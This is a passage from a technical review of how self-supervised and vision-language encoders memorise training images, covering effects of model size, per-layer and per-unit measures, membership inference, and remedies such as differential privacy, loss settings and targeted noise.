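| 49 million | 43.4 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 48.3 |
| 87 million | 44.2 | 42.1 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| 195 million | 43.4 | 41.9 | 48.0 | 51.1 |

Longer training improved every encoder's performance on all of ImageNet, but on the small subset it left the smallest encoder's performance unchanged and made the two larger ones worse. The encoders trained for the same number of steps on both data sets, so they made ten times as many passes over the small one, up to 8,000. Repetition may therefore account for much of the difference between the data sets, but not for the difference between encoders on the same data.

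These results are among the best evidence that size promotes overfitting in self-supervised encoders. They are averages over many images, so they don't show which images the larger encoders memorised, and none of the encoders has an SSLMem or déjà vu score. The results suggest that size matters most when an encoder makes many passes over a small data set.

### Rare images

Another explanation is that larger networks can fit more of the unusual examples in their training data. Feldman explains that this can be useful because large collections contain a few common kinds of image and many rare ones. Some rare kinds appear only once in the training set, so a network can't learn them from what several examples have in common.

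Suppose a training set has 100,000 photographs, and 20,000 rare kinds of picture each make up one in 100,000 of all photographs. By chance, about 7,400 of these kinds will appear exactly once in the training set, and together they make up about 7.4% of new photographs. A classifier will probably get most of those new photographs wrong if it ignores single examples, but memorising them gives it a chance of recognising the next picture of the same kind.

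A rare kind of animal and a meaningless oddity each appear to the classifier as a single unusual picture, so the useful examples can't be distinguished in advance. Memorising both can therefore be the best policy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) shows that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical data sets. It also points out that memorising can make a model worse when many labels are wrong.

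### Overlapping augmentations

Feldman's argument depends on labels. Wang and colleagues adapt it to encoders by using the overlap between augmentations of different images. This overlap is also why typical pictures tend to get low SSLMem scores.

Suppose training brings all augmentations of each training image to within a distance $c$ of one another. Now take a typical image $x$ and an encoder $g$ that did not train on it. Every augmentation of $x$ resembles an augmentation of some training image. One can therefore get from any view of $x$ to any other through a chain of overlapping training images. If the longest chain involves $b$ of them, then

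$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(g,x)\le b\,c$$

An encoder $f$ trained on $x$ has a loss of at most $c$. With $c=0.05$ and $b=3$, the loss is at most 0.05 for $f$ and 0.15 for $g$, so the memorisation score before scaling is at most 0.15.

An outlier has no such chain. The encoder trained on it still has a loss of at most $c$, but nothing in the other encoder's training brings the outlier's augmentations together. That encoder's loss on the outlier could approach 2, the largest possible distance between two vectors of length 1. Wang and colleagues assume that encoders respond smoothly to small changes in a picture, which also limits the loss, but only loosely. Outliers can therefore have much higher scores than typical images.

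Memorising an outlier can also help with new pictures that resemble it. If a new picture $z$ is within $\beta$ of one of the outlier's augmentations, its representation is within $L\beta+c$ of the outlier's, where $L$ limits how quickly the encoder's output can change. So an encoder that keeps $c$ small for the outlier will place similar rare pictures close to it.

Encoder size matters because the assumption that training reaches $c$ for every image may not hold for a small network. A small network may have to leave some images poorly aligned, and doing this to outliers raises the average loss only slightly, because each outlier affects only one term. A larger network may be able to align the outliers too. This would lower the loss on an outlier for the encoder trained on it, and could raise the outlier's score.

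The argument explains why some images score higher than others in the same kind of encoder, but it doesn't prove that memorisation grows with size. It doesn't account for how the reference encoder's loss changes when both encoders get larger. If a small network already aligns every training image, extra parameters won't necessarily raise the score.

The evidence is consistent with the claim about outliers, since the most memorised images tend to look atypical. In a ResNet9 trained with SimCLR, Wang and colleagues found average memorisation scores of 0.817 for the 50 most memorised images and 0.086 for the 50 least memorised. Some gap was inevitable because they selected the images by score.

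If the overlap argument is right, stronger augmentations should also reduce memorisation, because they make views of different images look more alike. In the same study, stronger augmentations did make single neurons respond less selectively to single images. But in the 2024 experiments with MAE, hiding 75% of each picture instead of 50% raised the SSLMem score from 0.283 to 0.307, and hiding 90% lowered it to 0.249. Accuracy also rose and then fell, so the increase in SSLMem may reflect better learning, while the overlap argument could help explain the decrease.

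If larger encoders memorise more because they accommodate rare images, most of the increase should come from outliers. Researchers could test this by scoring the same images with small and large encoders. In the Pythia language models, the number of recollected sequences grew fastest with size, which broadly fits this explanation. The published comparisons of image encoders by size report average scores, which can't show whether outliers account for most of the increase.

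### Fewer repetitions

A larger network might also memorise more because it needs fewer passes over an example. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 100,000 random sequences of 100 zeros and ones. They showed some sequences far more often than others, with the frequency falling in proportion to a sequence's rank. Larger transformers needed fewer presentations to memorise a sequence, although the data had no structure to help them.

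The transformers also got better at memorising as they trained. Within a model, the number of presentations $n_k$ needed to memorise the sequence of rank $k$ followed

$$n_k\propto k^{-\alpha}$$

with $\alpha\approx 0.7$ for transformers with 12 layers and 0.85 for those with one. For the 12-layer models, a sequence that was ten times rarer needed only about a fifth as many presentations, since $10^{-0.7}\approx 0.2$. Rare sequences accumulate their presentations later in training, when the model already has practice at memorising. The exponent was about the same for all model sizes, but in larger models the improvement continued to rarer sequences.

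To test the effect of practice directly, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new ones halfway through training. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after a single presentation. They call this effect meta-memorisation. (At the fixed learning rate they used, some still larger models failed to converge, and the comparison leaves those out.)

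The evidence on real text is mixed. *TRAP* (2026) reports that, among Pythia models trained with the same settings, size mostly changed how quickly they memorised examples and had little effect on how much they eventually memorised. But *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), which studied Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, did not find faster memorisation in larger models. It did find that larger models forget less.

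Eichin and colleagues followed 32 sequences of each type per model and chose the memorised ones from each model's own list. They therefore compared different texts at different model sizes, which could hide a difference in speed. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment gives cleaner evidence about speed, but it used random sequences, which are very different from photographs.

Less forgetting would also reduce the number of repetitions a network needs. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, updates from other training data tended to interfere with sequences that occurred more than five times, so those sequences needed repetition to stay memorised. The updates interfered much less with rarer memorised sequences. If larger encoders also forget less, this could help most with large data sets, where an image's appearances are far apart.

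Attri and Guth provide only indirect evidence about speed in image networks. They varied the width to find out how much a network could memorise, but they report the number of passes required for just one width. Their formula for it, $a+b/n$, still suggests something like practice. Multiplying by the number of images $n$ gives the total number of presentations:

$$n\,t_{95}(n)=a\,n+b$$

The network needs about 75,000 presentations however many images there are (the term $b$), plus about 35 more for each image. $b$ was nearly the same whether the network trained on correct labels or on random pixels. This would make sense if a network first has to learn something that makes all later memorisation easier, whatever the images show, although Attri and Guth did not identify the cause.

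Larger encoders don't always learn faster in other respects. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, the larger DINOv2 model, ViT-g, started out worse than both smaller models at matching points between views of an object, and took about 100,000 training steps to catch up. This test measures general learning rather than memorisation.

If larger encoders memorised more only because they memorise faster, the gap between them and smaller ones should shrink with long training. In the SSLMem comparison on CIFAR10, encoders of different sizes still differed slightly in memorisation after 600 epochs. Measuring SSLMem throughout training for two sizes would show whether the gap was closing.

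### Memorisation by layer

If extra layers or neurons store extra images, the location of memorisation could help explain the effect of size. In their localisation study, Wang and colleagues introduced two measures for this, LayerMem and UnitMem. LayerMem applies SSLMem to the output of a single layer and averages over $N$ training images:

$$\mathrm{LayerMem}(l)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{SSLMem}'_{f^l,\,g^l}(x_i)$$

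Here $f^l$ and $g^l$ are the outputs after layer $l$ of encoders trained with and without the images, and SSLMem′ is the version that divides by the sum of the two losses. A layer's output depends on the layers before it, so Wang and colleagues subtract the previous layer's score to measure how much each layer adds.

Memorisation accumulates with depth. In the ResNet9, the score was 0.091 after the first convolutional layer and 0.308 after the eighth, and every layer added roughly the same amount. One might expect a deeper network to end up with a much higher score, but each of its layers adds less:

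| Network | Convolutional layers | Average increase per layer after the first |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet9 | 8 | 0.031 |
| ResNet18 | 17 | 0.014 |
| ResNet34 | 33 | 0.009 |
| ResNet50 | 49 | 0.006 |

The ResNet50 has about six times as many convolutional layers as the ResNet9, but each layer adds only about a fifth as much to the memorisation score. The final scores are therefore close, between 0.295 and 0.335, so the build-up of memorisation across layers is not a reason for deeper encoders to memorise much more overall.

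Part of the rise with depth may also come from later layers being able to ignore more of the differences between two augmentations of an image. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which differ between augmentations of any image, so training on the image can't make their outputs agree very well. A low LayerMem score in an early layer therefore doesn't mean that the layer stores nothing about the image.

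In vision transformers, fully connected layers add more memorisation than attention layers, which combine information from different patches. In a ViT-Tiny trained with MAE on CIFAR10, the fully connected layers in blocks 2 to 12 added 0.189 in total, and the attention layers added 0.085.

The fully connected layers thus account for about 69% of the increase. But they also hold about two thirds of each block's parameters in a standard vision transformer, so they may not memorise more per parameter than the other layers. In ResNet9, however, a layer's size did not predict how much memorisation it added.

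An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests how the two kinds of layer might work together. They replaced the training sequences partway through training, then restored the final network's fully connected layers to their state before the change. The combined network predicted the old sequences better than chance, although the final network had forgotten them. The fully connected layers had evidently stored the sequences, while the attention layers had learned a more general way of identifying them.

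In the one-layer models, widening the fully connected layers helped until they were about as wide as the vectors passing through the model, but brought little improvement after that. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise faster because their attention layers can pass on more information about each sequence. If encoders work similarly, the effect of extra parameters will depend on where they are added, which could be one reason total size predicts memorisation poorly.

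### Neurons that respond to one image

UnitMem measures how strongly a unit responds to one training image compared with the rest. A unit is a neuron in a fully connected layer or a channel in a convolutional layer. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation over augmentations of the image that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation for all other images, then

$$\mathrm{UnitMem}(u)=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

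A unit that responds equally to all images scores 0, and one that responds to only one image scores 1. A unit whose average activation is 0.9 for one image and 0.1 for the others scores 0.8.

Wang and colleagues found highly selective units in every layer. In the ResNet9, they compared UnitMem for the images with the highest and lowest SSLMem scores:

| Layer | Most memorised images | Least memorised images |
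|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 0.507 | 0.235 |
| Last convolutional layer | 0.522 | 0.248 |

Unlike LayerMem, selectivity barely changes with depth in a self-supervised network, and most units remain more selective for single images. In a supervised network, by contrast, many units in the later layers respond to a whole class.

Such units might detect a feature that few images contain. To test this, Wang and colleagues measured UnitMem on a set of images that nearly all showed vehicles with wheels. A wheel detector should have responded to most of the images and scored low, but some units had very high scores. Those units can't have been detecting wheels, though they could have been detecting something rarer, such as an unusual paint pattern.

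UnitMem has no reference encoder, so it can't show whether a unit responds to an image because the encoder trained on it. If a training set includes one zebra, a unit that detects stripes will score high, even if the encoder learned about stripes from other pictures and would have responded to the zebra without training on it. This is less worrying because UnitMem's results overlap with those of SSLMem, which does use a reference encoder. An image with an SSLMem score of 0.891 was the strongest trigger for five of the most selective units in the last layer.

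Wang and colleagues also checked UnitMem by training a single selective unit on one new image. The unit's score rose from 0.754 to 0.826, while the other units' scores stayed the same. UnitMem therefore responds to memorisation, but not every high score is necessarily due to it.

A larger network has more units, so it could use more of them to memorise individual images. This is a guess, because the published UnitMem results compare layers, data sets and training methods, but not encoder sizes.

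### Larger encoders can also handle new images better

All these explanations concern a larger encoder's behaviour on its training images, but the membership gap also depends on its behaviour on new images. If a larger encoder aligns the augmentations of new images much better, the gap could shrink even though the encoder also aligns those of its training images better.

Suppose a small encoder has an alignment loss of 0.30 on an image if it trained on that image and 0.50 if it didn't. For a large encoder, the losses might be 0.20 and 0.35. The difference falls from 0.20 to 0.15, so the large encoder seems to memorise less. But dividing each difference by the sum of the two losses gives 0.25 for the small encoder and 0.27 for the large one, so the large encoder seems to memorise slightly more. The published comparisons by size give only the final scores, so they don't show how each loss changed.

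Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) showed in *Parameters or Privacy* how the gap can grow, using linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Their models had more parameters than training examples, so they fit the training data exactly. The outputs for members therefore vary as much as the true values do, however many parameters the model has. But the outputs for non-members get closer to zero as parameters are added, so an attacker can guess that examples with outputs far from zero are members.

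Let $\gamma$ be the number of parameters per training example. If the data have many more input variables than the model uses, Tan and colleagues' result simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{variance of outputs for non-members}}{\text{variance of outputs for members}}\approx\frac{1}{\gamma-1}$$

At $\gamma=2$, the variances are equal and the attack can't do better than guessing. The best possible attack on the model's output is right about 66% of the time with 5 parameters per example, about 74% with 10, and about 90% with 101.

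This proves that extra parameters can make members easier to identify, but it doesn't answer the objection about encoders. The model's outputs for new examples shrink towards zero because it has learned little that applies to them. The outputs of a larger encoder that has learned more general features would not shrink in this way.

*A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (2022) reports a case where the objection holds. Increasing the size of classifiers alone made them more accurate and made membership inference easier. But with suitable regularisation, which restricts how closely a model fits its training data, a larger classifier could be harder to attack than a smaller one with the same accuracy. Regularisation doesn't reliably prevent attacks, since Tan and colleagues proved that a common form of it makes their linear models easier to attack.

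For encoders, the balance probably depends on the amount of data. In Xie, Zhang and colleagues' experiments with masked encoders, the largest models were the most accurate when trained on all of ImageNet. When trained on a fifth of it, a model with 655 million parameters reached at best 84.4%, slightly below the 84.7% of one with 195 million. The objection is therefore strongest for large data sets, where extra parameters still improve results on new images and an encoder has less capacity for each training image.

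## Can memorisation be reduced without harming the encoder?

Researchers have reduced some kinds of memorisation with little or no loss of accuracy. Changing one setting of the training loss can lower déjà vu scores sharply while linear-probe accuracy stays almost the same, and adding a little noise to CLIP's text representations lowers CLIPMem and raises accuracy. Encoders get worse when they train without their most memorised images or with strong privacy protection, but this is weak evidence that they need memorisation, because both changes also affect much of what an encoder learns besides memorised details.

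### Training without the most memorised images

In 2024, Wang and colleagues pre-trained a ViT-Base on ImageNet with MAE, then removed the 20,000 images with the highest SSLMem scores and trained again. For comparison, they also removed 20,000 random images. They tested the encoders on several tasks, including recognising food (Food-101) and flowers (Flower102).

| Test | All images | Without the most memorised | Without random images |
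|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, probe accuracy | 68.2% | 58.9% | 62.9% |
| Food-101, probe accuracy | 59.0% | 50.1% | 53.1% |
| Flower102, probe accuracy | 60.1% | 51.5% | 55.3% |
| Separating objects in scenes, overlap in percent | 45.4 | 43.8 | 44.4 |
| Estimating depth, error (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.311 | 0.302 |

Removing 20,000 random training images lowers the encoder's ImageNet score by 5.3 points, because the encoder has less to learn from. (If it trained on the usual 100,000 images, this removed a fifth of them.) Removing the most memorised images instead lowers the score by a further 4.0 points, so the choice of images explains less than half of the total drop.

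The extra drop in performance is smaller for the last two tasks, at 0.6 points of overlap and 0.009 in depth error, and these figures have no error margins. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder for both tasks, which may have made up for some of what it did not learn in pre-training.

The encoder in the table may not be the one described, because the same paper's main results give an accuracy of 60.4% for a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet with MAE, and 68.2% for DINO. Either the settings differed or one of the labels is wrong. The comparison between the two kinds of removal doesn't depend on this, and Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with small MAE encoders trained on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10. It held even when they tested an encoder on a different data set from its training set.

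The reason these images matter is less clear. The most memorised images tend to be unusual, so removing them makes the training set less varied as well as smaller. Losing that variety could harm the encoder even if memorisation itself did not help it.

The long-tail argument makes this distinction less clear, because learning about a kind of image that occurs only once may amount to memorising it. A better control would be to remove images that are equally unusual but have lower SSLMem scores. If that harmed the encoder as much, variety would be the more likely explanation.

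### Switching off selective units

Wang and colleagues tried a different kind of removal in their localisation study, setting some units of a trained ResNet9 to zero. They chose the units by UnitMem, which measures how strongly a unit responds to one image compared with the rest. With all its units, the encoder's accuracy on CIFAR10 was 70.4%. It fell to 53.0% without the 10% of units with the highest UnitMem in each layer, to 58.1% without a random 10%, and to 62.6% without the 10% with the lowest UnitMem. The order was the same on SVHN and STL10.

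This result partly follows from how UnitMem works. A unit with a score near zero responds almost equally to every image, so it gives a classifier very little information, and removing it should do less harm. The responses of high-scoring units vary more between images. These units may be useful because they detect uncommon features, whether or not the encoder learned those features from a single image.

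Another experiment in the study has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues replaced layers of a CIFAR10 encoder with the corresponding layers of an STL10 encoder. Replacing the layers that add the most memorisation lowered accuracy on CIFAR10 the most, but it also raised accuracy on STL10 the most. Those layers evidently contain features suited to a whole data set, so memorised images alone can't explain their importance.

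### Penalising close agreement

Instead of removing anything, one can change the loss so that the encoder has less reason to memorise. In their 2024 study of SSLMem, Wang and colleagues added a term that rewards the encoder for keeping two views of an image apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}}-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}}$ is the usual training loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the alignment loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a small MAE encoder on CIFAR10 and SVHN, increasing $\lambda$ lowered both SSLMem and accuracy.

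Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence that encoders need memorisation. But the penalty applies to every image, including those the encoder could align without memorising them. As they point out, close agreement between views also helps an encoder recognise new images. Discouraging it would therefore probably lower accuracy even in an encoder that had memorised nothing.

### Differential privacy

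Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can change the finished model. Training usually achieves it by capping each example's effect on every update and adding random noise. A number called epsilon describes how strict the limit is, and lower values are stricter.

Wang and colleagues used it to train small MAE encoders on CIFAR10:

| Epsilon | SSLMem | Linear-probe accuracy |
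|---|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 0.307 | 69.4% |
| 20 | 0.182 | 54.2% |
| 8 | 0.107 | 33.7% |

At an epsilon of 8, SSLMem falls by about two thirds and accuracy by half. Worse learning probably accounts for only part of the fall in SSLMem. Among the SimCLR encoders of different sizes, SSLMem changed by about 0.0034 per percentage point of accuracy. At that rate, losing 36 points of accuracy would lower SSLMem by 0.12, but it fell by 0.20. (The rate comes from encoders with accuracies between 71% and 81%, so it may not apply this far down.)

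The noise affects every update, so it makes general features harder to learn too. The loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show that the encoder needed what it could no longer memorise. CIFAR10 was also an unfavourable test, because Wang and colleagues borrowed a training method designed for much larger batches than such a small dataset can provide. With more images in each batch, the noise would matter less relative to what the images have in common. The loss of accuracy could therefore be much smaller for an encoder trained on millions of images, but this experiment can't show how much smaller.

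Differential privacy is the only remedy here with a formal guarantee, but the guarantee is loose at an epsilon of 8. An attack that wrongly flags one in 10,000 non-members could still find up to about 30% of members. Differential privacy is also harder to apply to contrastive training than to some other methods, because each picture serves as a negative for the others in its batch, which makes its influence harder to cap.

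In the localisation study, Wang and colleagues found that stricter privacy lowered the average UnitMem but left some units highly selective. This is compatible with the privacy guarantee, since a high UnitMem score doesn't always indicate memorisation.

### Loss settings that lower déjà vu scores

In 2023, Meehan and colleagues found that raising VICReg's invariance weight reduces memorisation. This weight determines how strongly the loss pulls the two views of a picture together. They trained encoders with different values of this weight on 100,000 photographs. Memorisation was close to its highest at the recommended value of 25. Raising the weight above 25 reduced the déjà vu score substantially and barely changed linear-probe accuracy.

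SimCLR's temperature had a similar effect. For both methods, the share of memorised photographs was largest within a narrow band of settings and dropped sharply outside it. Meehan and colleagues plot these results without listing the values, so the exact loss of accuracy is unknown.

Surprisingly, a stronger pull between views reduces memorisation, and Meehan and colleagues don't explain why. Memorising a link between background and object may require both this pull and the terms that spread out the representations. When the pull has a very low weight, training does little to make the encoder link them. A very high weight makes the spreading terms count for less, so the encoder may keep less of the detail that distinguishes one photograph from another. Memorisation would then peak somewhere in between, but nobody seems to have tested this.

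The main limitation is that Meehan and colleagues measured the effect at the projector, and discarding the projector already brings VICReg's déjà vu score close to zero. Changing the invariance weight may therefore add little protection for someone who releases only the backbone. Changing SimCLR's temperature could help more, because SimCLR's backbone memorises about as much as its projector, but only if the improvement carries over to the backbone, which the published comparison doesn't show.

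The small drop in accuracy is also less surprising given that a linear probe gains almost nothing from memorised links between background and object. SSLMem measures how well an encoder aligns the views of an image, which is much more closely related to how useful its representations are. This may be why SSLMem tends to rise and fall with accuracy while the déjà vu score often doesn't. Measuring SSLMem in VICReg encoders with different invariance weights would show whether adjusting the weight reduces memorisation in general or only the kind that the déjà vu test detects.

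### Less memorisation and better accuracy in CLIP

In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that CLIP memorised less and was more accurate when they added random noise to the text representations during training, before the model compared them with the images.

| Noise (standard deviation) | CLIPMem | Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.438 | 63.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.428 | 64.0% |
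| 0.15 | 0.417 | 65.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.436 | 63.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.491 | 57.0% |

The gain in accuracy at a noise level of 0.15 is larger than the error margins of about 0.9 points. CLIPMem falls by only 0.021, about the difference between a ViT-Base and a ViT-Large, and its scores have no error margins. With too much noise, memorisation rises and accuracy drops, perhaps because the captions no longer describe the pictures well enough for the model to learn anything general from them.

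Using five captions per picture also lowered CLIPMem and raised accuracy to 64.9%. Captions written by GPT-3.5 worked about as well as human ones. But accuracy rose only when training used all five captions equally often. With one of the five picked at random each time, accuracy was 62.4%, slightly below the result with a single caption per picture.

Another option is to hide random words in the captions, as Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri proposed in 2024. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes this as the most effective remedy Jayaraman and colleagues tried and says it did not severely reduce the model's usefulness. Wang and colleagues stress that it did lower performance. The two descriptions are compatible if the drop was moderate.

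These results seem to contradict the removal experiments with MAE, but Wang and colleagues also removed memorised examples from CLIP's training data, which allows a more direct comparison. On COCO, removing the 100 most memorised pairs made the model more accurate than removing 100 random ones. The advantage shrank as they removed more pairs, and between 400 and 800 pairs, removing the most memorised ones became worse than removing random ones. With 75,000 pairs from another collection, CC3M, this reversal came between 1,600 and 3,200 removed pairs.

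Wang and colleagues suggest that the most memorised pairs either have wrong or useless captions, in which case removing them helps the model, or are merely unusual, in which case removing them hurts it. To check this, they gave 200 CIFAR10 images the wrong label and trained a classifier. Removing the most memorised images helped most when about 200 were removed, as expected if the wrongly labelled ones went first.

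An encoder trained only on images has no captions or labels that could be wrong, so more of its highly memorised examples should be useful. Image collections still contain some worthless pictures, such as corrupted files. The smallest removal in the CIFAR10 experiment with MAE was 500 of 25,000 images, so the experiment would not have shown any benefit from removing only a few dozen bad ones.

### Treating only the memorised examples

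The remedies so far either remove examples or change the training of all of them. In 2026, Wang and colleagues kept every example and changed the training of only the most memorised ones. Partway through training AudioCLIP, which links sounds, images and text, they used MultiMem to find the 5% of examples the model had memorised most. For the rest of training, they added noise only to the representations of those examples. As a control, they added the same amount of noise to other groups of examples.

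| Examples that received noise | MultiMem | Correct match among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.332 | 36.9% |
| Random | 0.329 | 37.2% |
| Least memorised | 0.338 | 36.1% |
| Highest loss | 0.280 | 39.9% |
| Most memorised | 0.262 | 43.3% |

The benefit of adding noise very likely comes from how the model treats the examples it would otherwise memorise. Noise did almost nothing when added to random examples, whereas it should have helped about equally in every group if it simply made training more robust. Adding noise to all examples gave a MultiMem score of 0.264 and 43.1% correct matches, nearly the same as adding it to the most memorised 5%.

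Removing the most memorised examples after training and then continuing for another 25 epochs also helped, but less. It lowered MultiMem to 0.282 and raised the share of correct matches to 39.3%.

Finding the most memorised examples requires a reference model, which would take a lot of compute for a large encoder. Choosing the examples with the highest loss doesn't require one. It gave about three quarters of the reduction in memorisation and nearly half of the improvement in matching that came from choosing the most memorised examples.

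The experiment is the most direct evidence that a model can memorise less and work better, but its results are hard to generalise because of its data set. AudioCLIP was trained on fewer than 9,000 recordings of city sounds, with spectrograms (pictures of the sounds themselves) as the images and category labels as the texts. In a related model trained on videos, the most memorised examples were mismatched. If the same is true of AudioCLIP, the noise may have helped by weakening the influence of bad examples, as removing badly captioned pairs did in CLIP.

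### Do encoders need to memorise?

The experiments are good evidence that encoders need unusual images, but much weaker evidence that they need to memorise them. Every intervention that lowered the image encoders' accuracy either removed part of the data or network, or interfered with training on all images. Accuracy held steady or rose when researchers targeted memorisation more narrowly, but they used a different measure of memorisation or models whose training examples can be mismatched.

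A fairer test would apply the AudioCLIP remedy to an encoder trained only on images. All the rare pictures would stay in the training set, but noise would make them harder to memorise. Researchers would also need to measure accuracy separately on rare kinds of picture, where memorisation should help most. If each rare kind makes up a tiny share of the test images, the encoder could get much worse at recognising them while its average accuracy stayed almost the same.

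Developers who want less memorisation in image encoders currently have some low-risk options, such as trying different loss settings and stopping training earlier, though neither guarantees that an attack will fail. Developers of models like CLIP can also vary the captions, add a little noise or remove badly matched image-caption pairs.

### Remedies and model size

Neither Meehan and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested a remedy on models that differed only in size. The loss-setting experiments used a ResNet101, the pruning experiment a ResNet9 and the privacy experiment a small transformer. The removal experiments used a ViT-Tiny and a ViT-Base, but on different data sets. Wang and colleagues measured memorisation in CLIP models with a ViT-Base and a ViT-Large, but reported the remedies only for the ViT-Base. In the 2026 study, Wang and colleagues also found more memorisation in larger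 CLIP models trained on the same data, but tested their remedy on AudioCLIP.

The results could easily change with encoder size. Differential privacy adds noise to every parameter's update, while the cap on each example's total contribution stays the same. With the same settings, the total noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it would be about seven times as large for a ViT-Large as for a ViT-Tiny. The larger encoder wouldn't necessarily be less accurate, because it may also learn more from each image, but the accuracy figures for a small encoder are a poor guide to how much accuracy a large one would lose.

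Removing rare images from the training data may harm larger encoders more than smaller ones, if larger encoders fit more of those images. Repeating the removal experiment with a ViT-Tiny and a ViT-Large on the same images would test this.
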